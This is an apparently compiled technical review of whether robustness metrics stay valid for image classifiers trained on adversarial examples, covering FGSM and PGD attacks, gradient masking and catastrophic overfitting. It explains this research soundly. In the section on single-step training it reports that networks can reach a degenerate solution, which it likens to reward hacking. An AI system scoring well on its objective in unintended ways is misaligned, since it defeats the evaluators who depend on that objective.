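# Whether standard robustness metrics remain valid for classifiers trained with adversarial examples

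## What robustness metrics measure, and how gradient-sign training works

An image classifier gives an image one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the prediction wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time.

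Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples. During training, the developer generates altered images and trains the classifier on them with their correct labels. People check whether the defence worked with robustness metrics, which are meant to measure how much alteration a classifier withstands. Most of these metrics rest on assumptions about how a classifier's error changes as its input changes, and researchers first checked those assumptions on classifiers with standard training, which uses only unmodified images. Adversarial training alters how the error changes, so a metric that worked well on ordinary classifiers may fail on adversarially trained ones.

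### Robust accuracy and the smallest perturbation

Nearly every metric estimates one of two quantities, and both require a way to measure the size of a change to the image, called a perturbation, δ. The usual measure is the l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The evaluator sets a limit on this norm, called the budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255, which allows each pixel to move up or down by up to 8 units on a scale from 0 to 255.

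Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, both unperturbed and under every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines it this way. Even a small photograph has far too many allowed perturbations to search them all.

The smallest adversarial perturbation turns the question round. It fixes the outcome, a changed label, and asks for the shortest way there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

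Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that k(x + δ) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the label that the classifier predicts for x. This is the distance from the input to the nearest point with another label.

Robust accuracy and the average size of the smallest misclassifying perturbation give much the same information. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) connects them through a curve. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose smallest misclassifying perturbation is larger than ε, so plotting it as ε grows from zero gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls. A robust accuracy figure is the height of this curve at one value of ε, and the average smallest perturbation is the area under it, if inputs the classifier already gets wrong count as distance zero.

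Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Under this definition, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. A classifier can also be accurate but not robust. In their example, two-by-two images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the two kinds differ slightly in overall brightness. One classifier uses the brightness and the other uses the direction of the line. Both have perfect clean accuracy, but the average smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured in the Euclidean norm, is 0.1 for the brightness classifier and about 0.71 for the other. The 0.1 figure depends on the brightness difference they chose for the illustration.

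### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Computing either quantity exactly is hard. Finding the exact distance for a neural network under the l-infinity norm is NP-complete in general, as *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes, so in practice the known exact methods become too slow on large networks. They do work on small ones. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples at ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and proved that none exist for the rest.

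For larger networks evaluators run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a damaging perturbation within the budget, and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. This is accuracy under attack. A successful attack settles the case for that image, because one misclassified point is enough. An unsuccessful attack leaves two possibilities open, that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. Hence

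accuracy under attack = robust accuracy + the share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed.

The last term is never negative, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Distances behave in the same way. Any perturbation that changes the label is at least as long as the shortest one, so an attack that searches for the shortest can only return a length that is right or too long. Both errors make a classifier look more robust than it is. (There are also verification methods that err in the other direction and return a distance within which the label provably cannot change.)

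Testing on more images does not stop an attack from underestimating adversarial loss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the sample average is an unbiased estimate of ordinary test error, whereas an attack's estimate of adversarial loss is biased towards safety, however large the sample. The paper calls the gap between true and measured loss the model's obscurity to that attack. This gap varies greatly between models. A stronger attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classification, from 75% to below 10%, but only marginally lowered the earlier figure of 47% for a network that other researchers had trained against a multi-step attack. PixelDefend's original 28-point lead came entirely from adversarial examples that the earlier attack had missed, and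 the stronger attack reversed the ranking.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The attacks that matter most here follow the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training minimises; it is large when the classifier with parameters θ gives a low probability to the true label y of input x. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, records for each pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget:

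x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

If the loss were linear in the input throughout the perturbation budget, no allowed perturbation would increase the loss more than the FGSM perturbation. FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each point it reaches:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

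Here Π is the projection, which under the l-infinity norm clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they concede that there might be isolated points with a far higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

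The same paper supplies the usual mathematical statement of adversarial training:

minimise over θ the expected value of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation around it is the developer's. If training drove this quantity close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the classifier on data of that kind. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so every practical method substitutes the output of some attack. Single-step training computes the perturbation from one gradient, as in FGSM, while multi-step training uses several, as in PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the corner of the box of allowed perturbations that the current gradient selects. The guarantee carries over only to the extent that this corner is close to the worst point in the box.

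Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. Their loss was

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y),

with α = 0.5 in all their experiments. (This α is a weight and has nothing to do with PGD's step size.) They describe 0.5 as an initial guess that worked well enough to leave alone. Each training step computes the gradient with respect to the images, builds the perturbed copies from it, and then updates the parameters on both halves. One detail of the update will matter later. The sign function is flat wherever it is not jumping, so the parameter update treats the perturbation as a fixed thing and takes no account of how the next perturbation will shift in response.

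On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. By the argument above, the network's 82.1% accuracy on those examples is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

In a later version of the method, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They also drew ε at random for each image because they had observed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Testing a fixed-ε network only at its training ε would therefore measure its robustness where it is highest.

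### A linear classifier, where FGSM is exact

All the difficulties so far disappear for linear classifiers. Take a classifier with three input features and a score f(x) = w·x + b, which predicts class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 when it is negative. Let w = (2, −1, 1), b = 0 and x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), with true label +1. The score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the prediction is correct.

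Changing a feature moves the score by that change times the feature's weight. Within a budget of ε, the perturbation that lowers the score most therefore moves each feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score drops by ε(2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε, where 4 is the sum of the absolute weights, or the l1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.9/4 = 0.225, which is the exact l-infinity distance to the boundary.

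The loss for label +1 rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are the reverse of those of w, or (−1, +1, −1). FGSM with ε = 0.25 therefore gives the perturbed input (0.25, 0.45, −0.15). Its score is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.15 = −0.1, so the label flips. (The features here are not pixels, so a negative value is allowed.) With ε = 0.2, the score would fall only to 0.1 and the label would hold. In this setting FGSM produces the worst perturbation within ε, so the failed attack proves that no perturbation of at most 0.2 per feature can flip the label. PGD with ε = 0.25 reaches the same result as FGSM in more steps. Starting from x with a step size of 0.1, it lowers the score to 0.5, then to 0.1, and finally to −0.1 after the projection trims the third step.

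The same distance can be computed without an attack by dividing the output margin by the l1 norm of the score's gradient. The output margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. A classifier with a single score is the two-class case in which the other score is always zero, so the margin here is 0.9. The gradient is w, whose l1 norm is 4, so the distance is 0.9/4 = 0.225. The l1 norm is used because it is the dual of the l-infinity norm; for Euclidean distance, the divisor would be √6 and the distance about 0.37. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule, and for several classes they take the smallest such quotient over all the rival classes.

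So the budget at which FGSM begins to succeed, the true smallest perturbation, and the margin divided by the gradient norm are all 0.225. FGSM can also be exact on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Because logistic regression is a linear classifier, FGSM misses no adversarial examples, so the 1% accuracy on FGSM images is the robust accuracy at that budget.

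For a linear score, adversarial training amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the score in favour of the true label before computing the loss. In the worked example, the logistic loss is 0.34 on the clean input and 0.74 on the FGSM input, so the mixed loss with weight 0.5 is 0.54. Because the gradient's sign always gives the worst allowed perturbation of a linear score, training can't lower the FGSM loss by weakening the attack, only by making the classifier withstand that perturbation better.

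### Where the agreement ends

Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at an input describes the loss exactly only at that input. How well it predicts the loss across the rest of the budget is the local linearity of the model. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it by the largest error of that prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |.

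A γ of zero means the loss is perfectly linear within the budget. They also prove that the change in loss under any allowed perturbation is at most the change the gradient predicts plus γ. An estimate from the gradient at x is therefore close to the true change when γ is small, but guarantees very little when γ is large.

FGSM can be exact even when the loss is not perfectly linear. In the worked example, the logistic loss is slightly curved and γ is about 0.11 at ε = 0.25, but FGSM is still exact because each component of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the box. FGSM can fail when signs change. Suppose a score depends on one feature and equals 0.9 at the input. To the right, it declines gently with a slope of −0.5. To the left, it rises over a small hump and then drops steeply, falling below zero at a distance of 0.1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 steps to the right and reaches 0.775, so the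 defence appears to succeed. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives a distance of 1.8, eighteen times the true distance. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training can produce it.

Whether adversarial training makes a classifier more or less linear depends on how the training was done. Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and found γ on the order of 10 with one or two steps, against 0.1 with four or more. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that a network trained with three PGD steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a linearity error about two orders of magnitude lower than an ordinary network's. That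 comparison used random perturbations instead of the worst ones, so it could miss nonlinearity confined to a narrow region. Still, the two results suggest that knowing a classifier was adversarially trained is not enough to decide which metrics to trust.

### The kinds of metric, and three senses of validity

Accuracy under attack is the fraction of images a classifier still labels correctly after a named attack with a fixed perturbation budget. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label for each input. Attack-free scores, the best known of which is CLEVER, estimate the size of that perturbation from gradients near the input. Output margins use only the scores the classifier already computes. Predictors of robustness on new data are measurements of a trained model,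 such as how flat its loss is, that are meant to predict its accuracy under attack on unseen images.

A robustness metric can be valid in three senses. It is valid as an estimate if it is close to the true robust accuracy or distance. It is valid for ranking models if the model with the better score is more robust, even if both scores are inaccurate. It is valid for ranking inputs if, within one model, it scores fragile inputs lower than robust ones.

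The linear classifier's output margin ranks inputs correctly by their distance to the boundary, but it does not measure that distance. Doubling all the weights raises the margin in the worked example to 1.8 but leaves the distance at 0.225, because the gradient norm doubles too. Comparing margins would therefore rank the rescaled classifier above the original, although the two make identical predictions everywhere. Within either classifier, every input's margin is divided by the same gradient norm to get its distance, so a larger margin always means a longer distance. With more than two classes, even a linear model can lose this property, because the divisor depends on which class is the nearest rival. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent when margin and distance rank inputs in the same order, and measures the agreement by Kendall's rank correlation,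 which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order.

Accuracy under a weak attack can overstate a model's robustness and can also rank models in the wrong order. Qin and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Under the attack they rated as weak, an adversarially trained network had 56.76% accuracy and a network trained with their own linearity penalty had 54.24%. Under their strongest attack, the order reversed, with accuracies of 48.79% and 51.13%. Two other methods in the same comparison, TRADES and CURE, each lost two to three points but stayed in the same order.

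The ranking of models by robust accuracy can also depend on the perturbation budget ε. If two models' robustness curves cross, their order at one ε is reversed at another, even when robust accuracy is computed exactly. Scionis and colleagues varied ε beyond the reference value of a public leaderboard that ranks defences using AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. All ten models tested on ImageNet with l-infinity perturbations moved at least two places.

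## How gradient-sign training changes a classifier

Training a deep network on FGSM examples can make it robust, or it can just make FGSM a poor attack on that network. Both outcomes produce a low training loss. In the second case, most robustness metrics can be misleading because they rely on the network's gradients, which point in the wrong direction for finding adversarial examples.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

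Single-step training evaluates the loss only at the point that FGSM picks, which need not be the worst point in the budget:

minimise over θ the expected value of L(θ, x′, y), where x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The parameters θ appear in this expression twice. They determine how the classifier responds to the perturbed image, and they also determine the gradient from which FGSM computes the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible family of networks therefore has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. At one kind,

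L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0,

so no allowed perturbation does any damage and the network is robust. At the other kind,

L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

so FGSM lands on a point with low loss while points with high loss remain elsewhere in the budget. This is the degenerate solution, and it is a case of gradient masking that the training itself brings about. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

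A network could also do well on FGSM examples by learning to recognise that kind of perturbation. In that case, perturbations computed on the trained network should still work against other networks. But they became weaker against ordinary networks too, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the training had damaged the attack.

A network could plausibly drift into this degenerate state even though each parameter update is computed without regard to how it will redirect the next perturbation. An update that lowers the loss at the current FGSM point usually changes the gradient at the clean image too, and the objective does not penalise a change that sends the next perturbation to a harmless corner of the budget. Once the network is in the degenerate state, its training loss is low, so further updates do little to move it out.

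### A one-dimensional example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an input can move along one axis by a perturbation δ between −0.03 and 0.03. The output margin is 1 at δ = 0, and the label stays correct as long as the margin is positive. Between −0.002 and 0.002, the margin has a slope of +10. Above that range the slope is −60, and below it the slope is −5, so the margin rises slowly as δ decreases below −0.002.

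| Perturbation δ | Output margin |
|---|---|
| −0.03 | 1.12 |
| −0.002 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 1.02 |
| 0.019 | 0.00 |
| 0.03 | −0.66 |

FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at δ = 0. The loss falls there as δ increases, because the margin rises, so FGSM steps in the negative direction to δ = −0.03. The margin at that point is 0.98 + 5 × 0.028 = 1.12, which is higher than on the clean input. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m, the attack reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.28. The worst case is at δ = +0.03, where the margin is 1.02 − 60 × 0.028 = −0.66 and the loss is 1.08.

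The label changes at a distance of 0.002 + 1.02/60 = 0.019, well inside the budget. Dividing the margin by the slope at the input gives an estimate of 0.1, more than five times the true distance. An evaluator who relied on either method would call this input robust.

If only the right-hand side changes, so that the margin stays at 1.02 for every δ above 0.002, the lowest margin anywhere in the budget is 0.98 and the classifier is now robust at this input. Yet the clean loss is still 0.31, the FGSM loss 0.28 and the gradient at the input unchanged. Single-step training uses a weighted sum of the clean and FGSM losses, so it assigns the two classifiers the same value whatever the weights. It never evaluates the loss in the region where they differ.

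Training on PGD examples would expose the difference. In the original example, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 reaches a misclassified point from about three quarters of random starts within the budget. From the rest, it keeps stepping back and forth across the small bump at the input. The average loss on the PGD examples would be high, so the fragile classifier would no longer be a minimum of the objective.

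### Measurements on Inception v3

To find out whether real networks end up in the degenerate state, Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3, a large image classifier, with one that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet with budgets of up to 16/256. The training attack was the single-step least-likely-class method (Step-LL), a close relative of FGSM. Step-LL takes one gradient-sign step towards the class the network scores lowest, whereas FGSM steps away from the true class.

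On 1,000 random test images, Tramèr and colleagues computed how much of the achievable loss the one-step attack Step-LL reached. This approximation ratio averaged 19% on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The figures must mean that the one-step loss was 19% and 7% of the best loss found, although they write that the attack gets "within 19% of the optimum loss". Read literally, that phrase would put the attack at 81% or more of the optimum and make the drop to 7% an improvement. But they treat the drop as a deterioration, and in their MNIST results the ratio falls to 0% for networks on which the one-step attack has nearly stopped working. They took the best loss from an iterative attack, so if that attack also missed the optimum, the true ratios are even lower.

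Even a ratio of 19% is low, but Step-LL still raised the ordinary network's error from 22.0% to 69.6%, because a label can change long before the loss reaches its maximum. The evidence for masking is therefore the fall in the ratio from the ordinary network to the adversarially trained one, since a low ratio alone doesn't prove it. The ratio fell similarly, from 17% to 8%, for Inception ResNet v2, a second architecture trained the same way.

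They also compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations for the same image. If the loss were linear, the two would point the same way and their cosine similarity would be 1. The average similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. For images with so many pixels, unrelated directions have a cosine similarity near zero, so after single-step training the first gradient carried almost no information about where the multi-step attack would end up.

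The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss around each image does not explain the weak one-step attack. A nearly flat loss would have left FGSM or Step-LL with no clear direction to follow, but it would also have shrunk the gradient. The loss was steeper at the images than before, yet a full step along the slope achieved a smaller share of the available increase in loss. Both can be true only if the slope changes a short distance from the image, as it does at the edge of the narrow strip in the one-dimensional example.

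Plots of the loss are consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane through a test image, with one axis along the sign of the network's own gradient and the other along the sign of a different Inception model's gradient. The loss surface curved sharply near the image, and its slope there was a poor predictor of the loss elsewhere on the plane.

In a further test, they searched each of 500 correctly classified images for up to 100 perturbations at right angles to one another, all aligned with the gradient and all able to change the label. On the ordinary network, they found more than 50 such perturbations for 30% of the images. On the adversarially trained network, at budgets of 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. Masking would also produce empty results, because the search depended on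 the same gradient that the training had made unreliable, so this test alone doesn't show that four images in five had become robust.

### When masking develops, and what prevents it

Single-step training does not begin in the degenerate state. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD as training went on. At iteration 4,000 the two losses were close at a budget of 8/255. By iteration 60,000 PGD produced a far higher loss than FGSM. The network's scores for FGSM examples and for examples from an iterative version of FGSM had begun to diverge at around iteration 8,000. (The change can also come abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.)

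Vivek and Babu noticed another symptom in the finished network. Increasing the size of the FGSM perturbation did not always raise the average loss, whereas after PGD training the loss rose steadily. The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example, where the larger step is the weaker attack because FGSM lowers the margin to 0.98 with a budget of 0.002 but raises it to 1.12 with the full budget of 0.03.

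How much the attack weakens also depends on the network. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues measured the approximation ratio of FGSM before and after single-step training for several architectures. In two convolutional networks, it fell from 17% and 25% to zero. In a fully connected network that was already close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. One convolutional network kept a ratio of 8% when they randomly blanked some input pixels during training, but only 1% when they didn't. They suggest that blanking helps by making the training perturbations more varied.

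If masking arises because the network influences its own training attack, removing that influence should reduce masking. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss. For two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the approximation ratio recovered to 13% and 18%, close to the ordinary network's 19%. This result supports their explanation better than the before-and-after comparison does, because ensemble training changes the one feature of the objective that makes the degenerate solution possible.

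The repair did not make these networks robust to attackers who know their parameters. Their error rates under iterative attack stayed close to those of the single-step-trained network. Gradients that point in the right direction help an evaluator measure robustness, but the network may still have little of it.

### Multi-step training makes the loss more linear

PGD computes a new gradient at every step. A bump in the loss surface at the clean image may send the first step in the wrong direction, but weakening the whole attack would require misleading gradients at step after step, from many random starting points. Training on PGD examples therefore tends to produce a different loss surface than single-step training does.

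One of the clearest measurements of how adversarial training changes a classifier's loss comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They took residual networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and continued training them on adversarial examples from DeepFool, which also recomputes its gradient at each step. Starting from trained networks let them isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They then estimated the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, given by the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. An eigenvalue near zero means that the loss is almost straight in that direction. The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell strongly on both datasets.

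They estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a small but finite distance. The finite distance matters because many networks consist of linear pieces and have no curvature within a piece. An attack is affected by how much the gradient changes across the neighbourhood it explores.

Curvature also affects how far an input is from the decision boundary. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient at the input, and ν the largest eigenvalue. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the input, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the smallest adversarial perturbation r, in the Euclidean norm, satisfies

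‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this bound approaches 1, the distance predicted by the gradient alone, as ν goes to zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and one third at ν = 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between these two directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 after it. So if two inputs have the same loss and gradient, the one with the more strongly curved loss can be much closer to the boundary, and an estimate from the gradient alone would miss this. The quadratic assumption would not hold for a surface like the one-dimensional example, where the slope changes sign within a tiny fraction of the budget.

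With the straighter loss, FGSM overstated the network's accuracy under PGD by much less. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gap fell from 38 points to four. The fine-tuned network was much more robust, but its remaining adversarial examples took less effort to find.

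To test whether lower curvature makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a residual network trained with the penalty kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for standard training and 43.7% for PGD training. In this comparison, reducing curvature was enough to produce most of the robustness gained from PGD training. Qin and colleagues' results with their linearity penalty also support this conclusion.

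Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, found similar evidence on ImageNet. They ran DeepFool on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained with a multi-step attack. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear, moves the input to the boundary predicted by that approximation, and repeats until the label changes, so it needs few steps when the classifier is nearly linear. Over 1,000 images, the median number of steps was four on the ordinary network and two on the adversarially trained one, and the maximum fell from 15 to four. The perturbation needed to change the label was about 17 times as large on the adversarially trained network, with a Euclidean norm of 3.618 compared with 0.209.

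Rahmati and colleagues found further signs of a flatter boundary using attacks that use only the predicted label. On the ordinary network, GeoDA, which assumes the boundary is nearly flat, needed perturbations about as large as those of another attack, HSJA. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA succeeded with much smaller perturbations than HSJA for the same number of queries.

Training with more than one gradient step does not always produce this effect. Qin and colleagues found that training with two PGD steps left the linearity error γ about a hundred times as large as training with four or more. They searched for the largest error with a separate 50-step attack, which may have missed it, so the true γ could be higher in either group. However, the search alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. An evaluator should therefore ask how many steps the training attack took, and preferably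 measure the linearity of the finished network.

### Weights, clean accuracy and output margins

An evaluator can also see some effects of adversarial training without running an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST and plotted their weights. FGSM training made the weights more localised and easier to interpret, with each filter responding to a compact part of the image.

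Gradient-sign training can raise or lower clean accuracy. In the same MNIST experiments, FGSM training lowered the clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the stopping rule and retrained on all 60,000 images, which may explain some of the larger network's gain. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6% in Inception v3 and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version.

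Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that makes it harder to fit the training data closely. This helps on a small dataset, where the main danger is overfitting. On ImageNet, networks already make many errors on the training data, and the constraint causes more. Their account fits their own results and the earlier ones on MNIST, but dataset size cannot be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10 has fewer training images than MNIST, yet PGD training at 8/255 reduced clean accuracy on it from 94.9% to 79.4% in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* also reports that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary test images and does not improve it.

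MNIST may be a special case for another reason. Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, so rounding each pixel undoes most perturbations of up to 0.3. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack. Because such a simple operation gives robustness on MNIST, results there are a poor guide to what a classifier must give up to be robust on other datasets.

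Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using PGD at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They measured each test image's output margin using the score of the correct class, so that misclassified images have negative margins. As the budget grew, the margins clustered more closely around zero. Predictions became less confident, and more images had slightly negative margins. On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy fell from 88.9% at a budget of 4 to 84.9% at 16.

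They trace the smaller margins to the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions. If the singular values are all equal, the layer stretches every perturbation by the same factor. If they vary widely, perturbations in some directions can grow a great deal. In most layers, the singular values were less spread out at a training budget of 16 than at 4. In the CIFAR-10 network, their standard deviation fell by a total of 4.75 across the layers where it decreased and rose by a total of only 0.44 across the others. These comparisons are between adversarially trained networks, so they show a trend with the training budget but not the size of the change from standard training.

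Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in margins and singular values when they trained with FGSM instead of PGD. Neither measure is therefore likely to distinguish a robust network from one that has reached the degenerate solution.

They describe the small margins as a concentration of examples around the decision boundary, but these margins are differences in the network's scores. Distance in the input can change in the opposite direction. Rahmati and colleagues found that images were about 17 times further from a ResNet-50's boundary after multi-step training. Both findings can hold because the distance depends on the margin divided by the gradient norm. For example, if training cut an image's margin from 10 to 3 and the gradient norm from 50 to 1, a nearly linear classifier's distance would grow from 0.2 to 3. A lower average margin after adversarial training is therefore not evidence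 that the network has become more fragile.

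## Detecting the sudden loss of robustness during training

A network trained on FGSM examples can gain robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose nearly all of it within one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is faster than robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually on test data while it still improves on training data. After catastrophic overfitting, FGSM no longer finds the adversarial examples that exist. A developer who logs only the training loss and the accuracy on FGSM examples will therefore miss the failure, and may even see these metrics improve.

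### What a training log shows

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD against this network, and the average PGD loss on test images never exceeded 1.05 times the FGSM loss. Then accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

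Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the weights at much shorter intervals. With three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In the most closely examined run, it took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Clean accuracy probably rises because the FGSM perturbations have become harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and the early failures tended to have small output margins from the start.

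A multi-step attack with too few steps can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Three steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, so this attack can't cover the full perturbation budget even when the gradients are good.

Varying the size of the FGSM step also reveals this failure. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a range of step sizes on a collapsed network that had trained at one fixed budget. Accuracy stayed high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. When they stepped against the gradient's sign, accuracy was instead high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network performs well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others. Vivek and Babu saw the same symptom in their finished network.

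### Random starts and their limits

FGSM training had a poor reputation by 2020 because the resulting networks usually failed under PGD. Wong and colleagues revived it with one change. They draw a random starting perturbation η, with each pixel uniform between −ε and ε, and take the gradient step from there:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ),

with the same clipping to the budget as in PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. Random starts raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of α = 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Training took about 12 minutes. Training with seven PGD steps, using the same techniques for speeding up the computation, reached 50.69% in 69 minutes.

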